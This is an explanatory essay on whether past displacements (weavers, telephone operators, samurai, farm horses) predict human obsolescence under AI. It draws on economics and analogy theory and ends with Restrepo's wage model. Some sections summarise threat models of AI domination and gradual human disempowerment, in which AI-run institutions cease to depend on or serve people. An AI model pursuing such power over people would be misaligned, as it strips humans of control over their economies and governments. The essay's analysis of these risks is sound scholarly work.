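# Where Historical Precedents for Human Obsolescence Under AI Break Down

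## What would it mean for people to become obsolete, and which past groups are compared with them?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), human obsolescence is the prospect that people will lose their economic and political importance because machines can do what people do, better or more cheaply. The worry is older than computers. In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. Two years later, as power looms spread through the cotton trade, he wrote in a private letter that if machines could do all the work that labourers did, there would be "no demand for labour", as Acemoglu and Johnson recount in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024).

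People cite history on both sides of the question of whether AI will make humans obsolete. Some point out that earlier machines destroyed jobs and that other jobs appeared. Others point to workers who lost their livelihoods, or to ruling classes that gradually lost power. Whether either comparison holds depends on what people stand to lose, and "obsolete" covers several different losses.

A group is displaced when it loses its economic or political role because other people, or machines, can fill that role better or more cheaply. For example, when the telephone company in a 1920s American town replaced its switchboard with dial equipment, callers could connect themselves, and the young women who had operated the switchboard lost their jobs. But the town's offices still hired typists, and its restaurants still hired waitresses. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024)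 counts 332 cities in its sample that had begun the switch to dial by 1940.

People become obsolete when they are displaced from every role that others would pay for or depend on. The same woman would now try the office, the restaurant, the school and the hospital, and at each a machine would do the work for less than she could live on. No one would need her outside work either, since the treasury would not rely on her taxes or politicians on her goodwill. This definition is strict, so a pensioner who earns nothing but whose vote can help unseat a government is not obsolete.

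*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment, which differ in how badly obsolescence would hurt people. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence while staying well off. A family might have a good house, excellent medical care and a comfortable income, but have no effect on the companies that AI systems run or the laws they draft. In absolute disempowerment, people lose the means to meet basic needs. AI-run firms might outbid the same family for land and electricity until it could no longer afford heating or food.

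Rising living standards are therefore no evidence against relative disempowerment. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write that even permanent disempowerment could coexist with material prosperity. They do not count handing decisions to machines as permanent disempowerment so long as people can still overrule the machines, replace them or revise the arrangement.

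*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build a decent life for themselves; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a whole loses its influence over where civilisation goes. Incapacitation is close to absolute disempowerment. Disenfranchisement resembles relative disempowerment, but it excludes the case where a single dictator runs the world with the help of AI, because a human would still be deciding, even though almost everybody else would have lost their influence. Comparisons with past groups need the wider notion of relative disempowerment, since in every past case the winners were human too.

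### The argument from dependence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control to AI through decisions by firms, officials and customers that each make sense at the time, without the sudden seizure of power found in familiar stories.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. Part of the reason is that people deliberately control them by voting and choosing what to buy. The other, less visible part is that those in charge depend on people. Factory owners need workers, governments need taxpayers and generals need recruits, so even those who care nothing for the public have to keep many people fed, healthy and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues call the deliberate control explicit alignment and the dependence implicit alignment, borrowing AI researchers' word for making a system pursue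 what people want.

AI then becomes a more competitive substitute for people in almost every function, from manual work and management to art and companionship. Firms that keep their human staff have higher costs than rivals that replace theirs, and managers who resist the change lose out to those who do not. This substitution weakens implicit alignment directly, because employers have little reason to please workers they do not need. It weakens explicit control indirectly, because consumers with less money have less influence over production, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its voters.

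The loss gets worse for two further reasons. First, institutions already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff, who tire, object or quit. Second, institutions influence one another. If a legislature tries to protect human jobs, for example, the companies that profit from replacing people will have growing sums to spend on persuading legislators and the public, and if they succeed, they will have even more to spend next time. This process ends with a loss of human influence that nobody can in practice reverse. It may even end in extinction, because human flourishing takes up a large share of the world's resources. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

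The plain-language summary of *Position*, the conference version of the paper, makes the strong claim that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests *only* because they could not thrive without human participation. A weaker claim is that this need was one support among several, in which case law, habit and conscience could keep institutions aligned after the need had gone. No society has ever stopped needing most of its members, so nobody can check directly which claim is right.

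Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' argument includes only feedback loops that reinforce the danger. Jedlička expects people who see their position slipping to form an opinion about why, organise, and fight, and expects this conflict to divert or even reverse the process. The complaint that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society without meaningful opposition goes a little too far. They do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that pressure on each institution spills over into the rest. However, they give reasons why resistance would be hard but don't show that it would fail. The conflicts Jedlička expects may also end badly for the people who start them.

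*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people can respond to political disempowerment through politics, because they will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That response works only if votes still influence governments that no longer depend on voters for much else, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

### Five groups that lost their place

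No whole population has become obsolete, so the evidence comes from groups that lost a role while the society around them carried on. Five such groups come up repeatedly.

Britain's handloom weavers prospered when machine spinning made yarn cheap. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016), Allen estimates that they numbered close to a quarter of a million at their peak, around 1810 to 1820. Their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson, as power looms began to spread. The weavers kept their work for a time, but for less and less pay, and at least 200,000 were still weaving by hand in the early 1830s.

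Farm labourers lost their place on the land during the Industrial Revolution but could still sell their labour, increasingly in towns and factories. *AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work* (2026) presents this as a success story in which new work far outweighed the work that machines destroyed. That is true over the long run, but the new work took a long time to arrive. Acemoglu and Johnson find that new kinds of task became widespread in Britain only after about 1850.

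American telephone operators, most of them young women, lost their occupation within a generation. When a city switched to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Yet Feigenbaum and Gross find no fall in the employment rate of later young women, who became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers instead. Women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later, they were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to hold a lower-paid job.

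The landed aristocracy differs from the other British cases because it had power to lose. Landowners dominated politics in the eighteenth century, but as manufacturing grew in the north of England, they had to share power with factory owners. They kept their estates and some of their privileges. Yamada notes in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* (2021) that such privileges in Western Europe generally gave way through slow bargaining.

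The samurai, Japan's hereditary class of warriors and officials, had no such bargain. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, a new government led by lower-ranking samurai ended the class's claim on public posts and conscripted soldiers from every rank. In 1876 it forced samurai to exchange their hereditary stipends for bonds worth roughly five to fourteen years' income, according to *Samurai disestablished*. Even so, *The Last or Lasting Samurai?* (Ichimura, Sawada and colleagues, 2025) finds samurai families over-represented among Japan's elites decades later, although Yamada stresses that many others lost their income.

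These groups were displaced, sometimes brutally, but none became obsolete. Each still had something to live on or bargain with. The young women who would otherwise have been operators had other work, in what economists might call a refuge sector, a part of the economy that still needs human work and takes in people displaced elsewhere. The aristocrats mainly had assets.

Some samurai had leverage, meaning something a group can withhold or threaten to win concessions, such as its work, taxes, military service, votes or revolt. Yamada argues that the Meiji government found places in the new administration, schools and banks for samurai with money or skills partly because they were the ones who could have led a rebellion. The bonds were a form of cushioning, meaning income, services, rights or time that limits a displaced group's losses. A group may also have allies. The weavers' anger fed a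 broader movement for parliamentary reform, which brought perhaps 60,000 people to a demonstration in Manchester in August 1819 that the authorities broke up by force.

The weavers were less protected in all these ways than the other groups. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, the state prevented workers from bargaining collectively, and Lancashire, where weavers were concentrated, offered little other work. Their long hardship fits the idea that these protections matter but does not prove it, because the five cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of any one protection.

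The protections also depend on one another. A worker with another job to go to can threaten to leave, and a worker with wages can save and buy property. If all demand for human work disappeared, several of the others would weaken at the same time, which is why *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats lost economic leverage as a route to lost political and social influence. It also argues that AI displacement could be permanent because AI's abilities are comprehensive, whereas workers in earlier transitions eventually found new roles. Kulveit and colleagues likewise regard past machines as narrow. A power loom, for example, could only weave.

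### How far AI has come

AI in December 2026 can do a much wider range of work than a loom. The strongest systems work as agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

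Still, there is no artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a system that does every kind of economically valuable work. Most working-age people in rich countries still live mainly by their labour, and the evidence on whether they are already losing jobs to AI is mixed. Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) caution that many catastrophe scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated, or on social conditions that may never arise.

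The argument about obsolescence depends on two conditions. AI would first have to become able to replace people across the whole range of work, cheaply enough that employers chose to do it. Then the consequences that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to follow. The history of weavers and samurai offers little evidence about the first condition, which depends on technology and cost. It is relevant to the second, but always at a smaller scale. Telephone operator jobs made up about 2 percent of employment among young American women, and Feigenbaum and Gross point out that the share of all workers affected was small compared with what people expect of AI. They also note that mechanical switching only replaced labour, while AI may replace some workers and make others more productive. A technology that did both could spread for years, displacing particular groups much as earlier machines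 did, without making people in general obsolete.

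## When does a difference between two cases defeat a historical lesson?

Someone who predicts AI's effect on workers from the power loom's effect on weavers is arguing from analogy. Philosophers call the case with the known outcome the source and the case with the unknown outcome the target. The argument is that because the two cases share certain features, the target will probably turn out as the source did. This conclusion can be false even when the cases do share those features. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has ever formulated an acceptable general rule for telling good analogies from bad ones.

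The obvious rule, counting similarities, gives wrong answers because some similarities weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is a reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more now than it did then. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars is the more likely home for it.

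In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed writing an analogy as a table with a column for each case. The rows show which features the cases share, and the columns show how the features of each case depend on one another. Hesse accepted an analogy only if the shared features helped cause the outcome in the source case and the target case was not known to lack anything essential to how that outcome came about. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat as though it flowed like a fluid. The total amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable once physicists discovered that this is not true of heat.

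Which differences are essential, however, depends on the conclusion. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, and one might guess by analogy that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The guess is correct, even though a box's extra dimension looks like an essential difference. The philosopher Paul Bartha's 2010 account therefore first requires whoever offers an analogy to explain how the features of the source case led to its outcome. A critic then looks for anything this explanation relies on that the target case lacks. Only such a gap, a critical disanalogy, defeats the argument.

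A difference matters only if it affects the mechanism that produced the earlier outcome. When dial exchanges replaced telephone operators, some young American women who would have become operators became typists instead, because offices needed people to type. Offices needed them because no machine could write a letter by itself. AI now can, so that difference matters. The fact that AI runs on chips and the dial exchange ran on relays doesn't matter, because the demand for typists didn't depend on the exchange's hardware.

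An analogy can succeed without a known mechanism. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, such as its colour and crooked path, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted electricity. He knew of no cause connecting the shared properties to this attraction, but he could propose an experiment to test his guess. Nobody can test human obsolescence on a small scale first, so arguments about it have to rely more on mechanism.

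Governments face the same problem with less time to think. In *Thinking in Time*, the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed that officials make lists before relying on a precedent. As War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the method, officials write down what they know about the new situation, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone brings up a precedent, they list how it resembles the present and how it differs. In the version in Silberzahn & Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011), decision makers also consider what those similarities and differences imply.

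The lists expose choices that a vivid comparison hides. Open Forum's *History rhymes* points out that people who liken Ukraine today to Czechoslovakia in September 1938 have decided, perhaps without noticing, that it doesn't matter that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. George, a political scientist at Stanford, also cites Neustadt and May's warning against relying on any single precedent. Officials know that AI can do long software jobs, but it is unclear whether young people are already losing work to it. Optimists presume that new kinds of work will appear and that people will do them more cheaply than AI.

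### The horse comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses several times around 1980. In a 1983 chapter, which Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted, he argued that displaced workers might not find other jobs, just as horses displaced from farming and transport were not guaranteed another use. He added that lower wages could delay workers' replacement, as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors, but machines would keep improving and wages could not keep falling because workers need enough to live on.

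The obvious differences between people and horses do not by themselves defeat an analogy between them. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding among different things, whether or not the things themselves are similar.

For a long time horses did well out of new machinery. A horse towing a barge could move about fifty times as much as one pulling a cart, and some observers expected canals to put many horses out of work, as *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts. But cheaper transport led people to ship more goods, and demand for horses held up. Railways then destroyed much of the long-distance coach trade. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 daily coaches in early 1830 had dwindled to one by 1833. Passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, however, and horse employment in English transport quadrupled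 between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*

The internal combustion engine first replaced horses off the farm, whose numbers fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). On farms, horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960 the American horse population was about 85 percent below its peak, and the amount of work horses did had fallen even further. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that about two-thirds of the farms still working their animals in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year.

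Economists use the term "lump-of-labour fallacy" for the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does leaves less for people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that someone in the early 1900s could have accused pessimists about horses of the same fallacy, and cited the animals' resilience until then. One Southern farm journal, quoted in Small Farmer's Journal's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South*, did reason in much this way, insisting that draft animals would not vanish at some inventor's command after serving for thousands of years.

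The same difficulty affects the human record. Suppose one person believes that displaced workers always find new work, and another believes that they find it until a machine can do nearly everything they do for less than it costs them to live. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should shift the odds between the two beliefs:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the record if "always" is true ÷ probability of the record if "until" is true)

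No such machine has yet existed, so both beliefs predict the same two centuries of recovery. The fraction therefore equals 1, and the odds don't change. The record is strong evidence against the cruder belief that every labour-saving machine leaves lasting unemployment. Horses are one real case of the "until" pattern, which is enough to make it worth investigating but not enough to make it probable for people.

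Knowledge of the machines would have helped an observer in 1918 more than a longer series of horse numbers. The number of farm horses was then at its peak, but there were already fewer jobs that only horses could do. Railways had replaced horses in one task but not in neighbouring ones. The first petrol tractors were also limited, because they were huge and could plough but not cultivate a field of growing crops. Manufacturers then removed the limits one at a time. A small, agile tractor went on sale in 1913, a mass-produced one in 1917, and one that could work between rows of crops in 1924. From 1932, rubber tyres made tractors more useful for hauling.

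A worker can be worse than a machine at every job and still be useful. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an invented example in which a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre takes the tractor as long as hauling 10 ton-miles, but takes the horse only as long as hauling 5. A farmer with three acres to plough can give one to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. Economists call this comparative advantage. If those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse's daily keep, though, the farmer does better without the horse. Comparative advantage therefore doesn't guarantee the horse work, although some economists think it guarantees work for people.

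The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but cheaper feed did not save the horses. The essay's author suggests, in a discussion below it, that other costs, such as shelter and the farmer's time, did not fall in the same way. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 the tractor was saving farmers about 760 million hours a year in the care of draft animals. Machines therefore displaced horses because they could do nearly all of a horse's work for less than the cost of keeping one.

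Leontief thought computers were becoming a general substitute for human labor. When he published an essay on the subject in September 1982, American unemployment was above 10 percent. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that the rate later fell to 5.5 percent or lower in several periods, even as incomes grew more unequal. The computers of 1982 could do some of a clerk's tasks but left many others to people, so they were closer to the railway than to the later tractor. Leontief's error is a reason to be cautious about claims that a general substitute has arrived, but it is not evidence that one never will.

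The usual objections to comparing workers with horses are that horses owned nothing, could not vote and did not choose their work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that Leontief missed several important differences, but he did mention voting. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he wrote, "Human beings are not horses; they can reason", and added that in a democracy they can vote. In his 1983 chapter, he even imagined Congress putting 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charging it to the military budget.

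These objections bear on different conclusions. Choice of work bears on whether people will lose their jobs, since a carter might retrain as a bookkeeper, which a carthorse could not do. But choice helps only while there are still jobs for people. These may include work that customers want a human being to do, a preference Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider the biggest barrier to full automation. Property and votes don't make a worker cheaper than a machine, so they mainly affect what happens to people who have lost their jobs, although voters could also restrict the machines. A horse without work depended on its owner, and slaughterhouses took almost half of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1956. People without work could use their shares or votes to claim part of what the machines produced. The comparison with horses could therefore hold for employment even if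 it fails for survival.

It is less certain that votes and property would continue to protect people from the horse's fate. *The Turing Trap* (2022), a later paper by Brynjolfsson, ties workers' political bargaining power to how hard they are to replace, as do Kulveit and colleagues. If that is right, the spread of AI could erode these differences between people and horses.

### Two biases in the record

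Historians know most about the groups that survived, because those groups left descendants and archives, while groups that scattered or died out left much less. Even good data can have this slant. A list of Japan's later elites can show which samurai families kept their place, but not how far the others fell. Employment figures for later generations of young women would not alone show the losses of women who were already telephone operators. The slant can also go the other way, because weavers who marched in protest are easier to find in the archives than weavers who quietly changed trade.

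The problem is worse for humanity as a whole, because permanent obsolescence could happen only once. Every historian writing before it would find only recoveries.

Every historical case also had people on both sides. Factory owners who no longer needed weavers still needed food that other people grew, and a crowd could frighten them. No one can estimate how much such needs and fears softened past displacements, because every past case involved them, which leaves nothing to compare against.

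The horse comes closest to an exception. The historian Matthew Lowenstein uses it as a precedent with different species on each side, in which nearly 6,000 years of mutual benefit ended within decades. People were fond of horses but still stopped giving them so much land. By Olmstead and Rhode's figures, American horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960. But people were the dominant side, and horses had no part in designing what replaced them, whereas people are designing AI. History contains no case of people living under dominant actors that were not human, so neither the lack of a past catastrophe nor the lack of a past success shows how dangerous that would be.

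### A test in three steps

Bartha's conditions and the horse example suggest a test for any precedent.

1. Name the mechanism that produced the earlier outcome, with evidence that it did so.
2. Ask whether AI removes that mechanism, weakens it or leaves it alone.
3. If AI removes or weakens it, ask what could replace it.

The telephone operators' successors found work because other local employers wanted young women with similar schooling. AI that could only answer calls would not affect that demand, but AI that could also type, keep accounts and serve meals for less than a waitress's wage would remove it. Something else might take its place, such as jobs in which customers insist on a person, or income that does not come from a job. If no replacement is likely to work, the operators' story is no longer a reason for confidence, though that would not prove that people will fare badly.

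## Where did displaced workers go in the past?

Displaced workers could usually find other work because each machine could do only part of what people wanted done. A spinning machine made yarn, but people still had to weave it, sew the cloth and sell the shirts.

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) separates two effects of technology on the demand for workers. Demand falls when machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect) and rises when new tasks appear that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Cheaper production also raises demand for workers, because customers who pay less for one product can buy more of it or of something else.

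Suppose a shirt takes ten hours of work: six of spinning, three of weaving and one of sewing. A machine then takes over the spinning, so a shirt needs only four hours. If shirts become so cheap that people buy two and a half times as many, the trade needs as much labour as before, because 4 × 2.5 = 10. But weaving now takes seven and a half of those hours, up from three, and spinning takes none, so a spinner has work only if she can learn to weave or sew. If people buy only one and a half times as many shirts, the trade needs six hours of work for every ten it used to need, and workers have to find the other four elsewhere in the economy.

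### What people bought as they grew richer

The largest such move was out of farming. About 40 percent of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and less than 2 percent do today. Imas explains in *What will be scarce?* that machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much. As people grew richer, they spent a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on manufactured goods, and later on services. Workers moved into the sectors where people were spending more. Economists call this shift between sectors structural change.

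Changes in prices and incomes can both shift spending toward services. When tractors make food cheaper, haircuts become more expensive by comparison, and this price effect alone may lead households to spend a larger share of their money on haircuts. An income effect occurs when a family gets richer and wants more haircuts and restaurant meals, even though relative prices haven't changed. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) measured both effects in 39 countries since the Second World War.

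They found that spending on services rises fastest with income. When the average American household in their data spent 10 percent more in total, it spent about 4 percent more on agricultural goods, 8 percent more on manufactured goods and 12 percent more on services. Across the 39 countries, income effects accounted for 98 percent of the shift of workers between agriculture and manufacturing and at least 73 percent of the shift between manufacturing and services. Imas, citing the version of the paper published in 2021, gives the overall figure as more than 75 percent.

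These are shares of the changes the model predicts, and the model fits services less well than farming. In an earlier study of services in the United States, Boppart gave prices and incomes about equal weight. Comin and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to how the two models treat people's sensitivity to prices. Either way, rising incomes were a large part of why cheap food didn't leave former farm workers idle.

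The sector that took in displaced workers changed as countries grew richer. In 2000, manufactured goods were a luxury for the average Tanzanian, in the economist's sense that spending on them rose faster than total spending. For the average Dutch person they had become a necessity, and their share of spending fell as incomes rose. Factories that take in former farm workers while a country is poor may therefore need a smaller share of its workers once it is richer.

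Rising incomes affect what people want, but they don't determine whether a person has to provide it. Services took in so many workers because restaurants, schools and hospitals could meet most of the extra demand only by hiring. For the same reason, Imas looks for future jobs for displaced workers in the relational sector, where customers value having a human provider.

### New kinds of work

Some of the hiring was for jobs that had barely existed before. In *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Bank of America's economists tried to calm fears about AI by saying that 60 percent of today's American jobs did not exist in 1940. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) make a narrower claim with the same number in *New Frontiers*. They estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its index since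 1940.

Census clerks use this index to sort the job descriptions that people write on their forms. The bureau adds a title once clerks have seen it often enough and managers consider it distinct. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and aeroplane inventors in the next one, but "airplane designer" entered the index only in 1950. "Sommelier" entered in 2010, although people had been choosing and serving wine in restaurants long before. Many new titles are specialities that became common, such as fingernail technician, or old trades with a new skill, such as solar electrician.

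The bureau does not count how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half of its workers held them. When they checked this method against the full records of the 1940 census, occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but by less than the method assumes. The 60 percent figure is therefore approximate, and it does not mean that most Americans now do something nobody did in 1940.

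For a displaced worker, the kind of new work matters more than the amount. Between 1940 and 1980, many new job titles were in factory and office work with middling pay. After 1980, most were in well-paid professions, and many of the rest were in poorly paid services. For workers without a college education, new jobs in personal and health services largely replaced new middle-paying jobs. When a factory worker lost a job in 1990, plenty of new work was being created, but much of it required a degree or paid less.

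Autor and colleagues also studied which inventions create new work. They compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of the tasks workers did in each occupation and what the occupation produced. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine resembled the tasks of mail handlers, so they classed it as automation. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails resembled what beauty workers sell, so they classed it as augmentation, meaning an invention that improves or extends what an occupation offers.

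Occupations with more augmentation patents gained new job titles and more workers, while automation patents reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. The pattern held when Autor and colleagues isolated the patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it more likely that the inventions caused the changes in employment.

New work depended on other inventions and on what customers wanted, and its creation could slow down. Automation alone did not guarantee it, at least in the occupations that the machines affected. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 partly to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and partly to slower creation of new tasks for workers.

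However, a comparison between occupations can miss new jobs if employers respond to automation in one occupation by creating jobs for the same people in another. Something like this seems to have happened after American cities replaced their telephone operators.

### The telephone operators and their successors

Feigenbaum and Gross could separate the effects on operators who lost their jobs from the effects on young women who would later have taken those jobs, because most cities switched to dial telephones all at once and similar cities switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924. Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. The main analysis covers 2,845 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920. Of these, 261 had switched by 1940, and Feigenbaum and Gross used the others to estimate what would have happened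 without the change.

Following individual operators was harder because women usually changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used public family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch to find the same women in successive censuses. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, both in cities that had switched and in cities that had not.

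Ten years after the first census, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain, partly because many would have left work to marry anyway. Among women of all ages who were still working, the switch made moving to a lower-paid occupation about 10 points more likely and lowered the typical pay of the occupations they held by about 5 percent. The census did not record wages until 1940, so the 5 percent figure is based on the women's occupations and could miss pay cuts within an occupation.

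Older operators were also more likely to move away. Few took similar jobs, such as running the switchboard of a hotel or a large firm. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 government survey in which 78 former operators from two cities described their situation a year after losing their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18, and 33 had found work elsewhere, including ten in shops and eight in offices. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

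The young women who came after them did better. Among white, American-born working women aged 16 to 25, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share working as typists and secretaries rose by about 0.5 points and the share in restaurants by about 0.8 points, together offsetting most of the loss. The youngest women more often went to work in restaurants, which paid less, while those in their early twenties more often found office jobs with pay similar to an operator's. The proportion of young women in work hardly changed. The estimate is not precise enough to completely rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs, but there is no sign of one in the data.

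Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for this recovery. The young women's share of office and restaurant jobs did not rise, so they did not seem to have pushed other groups out of those jobs. Wages did not clearly fall, although a change of up to about 10 percent could have gone undetected. Dial telephones also did not make local businesses much more productive. They saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, and the telephone company often raised its charges after switching to dial.

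The best explanation is that other employers found uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor who could not compete with the telephone company for staff before might now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients.

This recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities, where most of the jobs went to men. In the cities where the Great Depression began most severely, young women's employment fell after the switch, presumably because few businesses were hiring. The operators were also almost all white, American-born women, who could apply for office jobs that many employers would have refused to other women. The next generation of a less favoured group might not have found other work so easily.

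### When the refuge was poor or late

National employment totals can hide losses like those of the older operators. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) points out that employment in Britain rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and that unemployment generally stayed modest while factories spread. This is good evidence that machines did not reduce the total amount of work. But the population was also growing quickly, and many of the 12 million were grandchildren of people who had lost a trade, or had no connection with them.

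Hand spinners were among the first to lose their work. Most were women who spun at home, often between other tasks, until spinning machines made yarn far more cheaply in the late eighteenth century. As in the shirt example, cheap yarn created work at the next stage of production, weaving. Mills also hired people to tend the new machines, but mainly in the Midlands and the north of England, which was little help to a married woman in a southern village. Her loss might not show up in unemployment estimates, since she still had a household to run and might never have been counted as unemployed.

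Displaced workers could turn to hand weaving for a time, until the power loom began to displace the weavers too. The weavers' pay collapsed, but by the early 1830s their number had fallen by no more than about a fifth from its peak. More may have left and been replaced by newcomers, but so many stayed that most probably had nothing much better to go to.

The Economist blames workers' hardship in this period mainly on politicians, for war and for tariffs that raised the price of food, rather than on machines. That may be right about the average worker, whose real wages barely changed between 1790 and 1840, a stagnation known as Engels' pause. But it cannot explain why weavers did so much worse, because other workers faced the same high food prices. New kinds of task did not begin to spread widely until around 1850, when a weaver who had been 25 in 1815 was 60.

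American bank tellers also gained jobs from one technology before losing them to another. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers rose. Bank of America cites this as one example of why AI need not destroy jobs. But in Lichtenberg's article, the essayist David Oks points out that customers later began to deposit cheques and send money by phone. Many no longer needed a branch, and the number of tellers has fallen steeply since the early 2000s.

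Competition from other workers can displace people too. As imports from China grew rapidly from the 1990s, American factories that made similar goods lost customers, which economists call the China shock. Autor and colleagues found that the occupations exposed to it gained new job titles more slowly, even after they allowed for changes in technology and in the number of workers. Factory workers were therefore losing existing jobs while fewer new specialities appeared in their trades. Autor and colleagues also cite a study by Kim, which found that import competition increased the proportion of managers. However, a machine operator whose factory had closed was unlikely to become a manager.

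Past cases give good reason to think that a society can replace the work it loses, as long as machines leave many tasks to people and other employers are hiring. They give much less reason to think that the displaced workers will get the new work. It often went to someone else, as when spinners lost their trade and weavers prospered. It could also be in another place, or come a generation later, too late for displaced weavers but in time for their grandchildren.

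## If AI can do every kind of work, what is left for people?

Displaced workers found other work in the past because each machine left most tasks to people. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also advises the AI company Anthropic, asks what would happen to wages if AI could do those tasks too. Restrepo assumes that AGI exists but not that it will do all work, since some might be left to people because computers are more useful elsewhere.

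### Wages when a computer could replace anyone

In Restrepo's model, either a person or a computer can do a piece of work. The computer uses up compute, meaning the computing capacity available to run AI systems, and some kinds of work take more of it than others. Suppose it takes 20 units of compute to replace an hour of bookkeeping. Then:

bookkeeping done = hours worked by people + (compute used ÷ 20)

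If nobody knows how to automate a task, the 20 becomes infinity, and no amount of compute can do it. AGI arrives when the number is finite for every kind of work. The economy's compute is limited at any moment, but Restrepo assumes it keeps growing without limit. For physical work, compute in the model includes the energy that machines use.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and feeding people, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing; otherwise its price will rise without limit. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, such as writing novels, though people might be sorry if the number of novelists never rose. Restrepo's other examples include hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

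AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that AI systems build power stations and only people maintain them. As compute grows, AI could build a thousand times as many stations, but the number of people available to maintain them would stay the same. Another station would then be useless and another hour of maintenance enormously valuable, so the owners would start using compute for maintenance. People may keep doing this work alongside the machines, but growth would no longer depend on them.

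From then on, the cost of compute determines what people earn. Suppose the bookkeeper could spend her hour negotiating with suppliers instead, which would take a computer 50 units. She is more useful as a negotiator, because each hour frees 50 units of compute for other purposes and not just 20. If a unit of compute produces 40 cents' worth of goods elsewhere, her hour is worth $20. An employer who had to pay her $21 would use a computer, and if one employer offered her $19, another could profit by offering more. So:

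hourly wage = compute needed to replace the hour × value of a unit of compute

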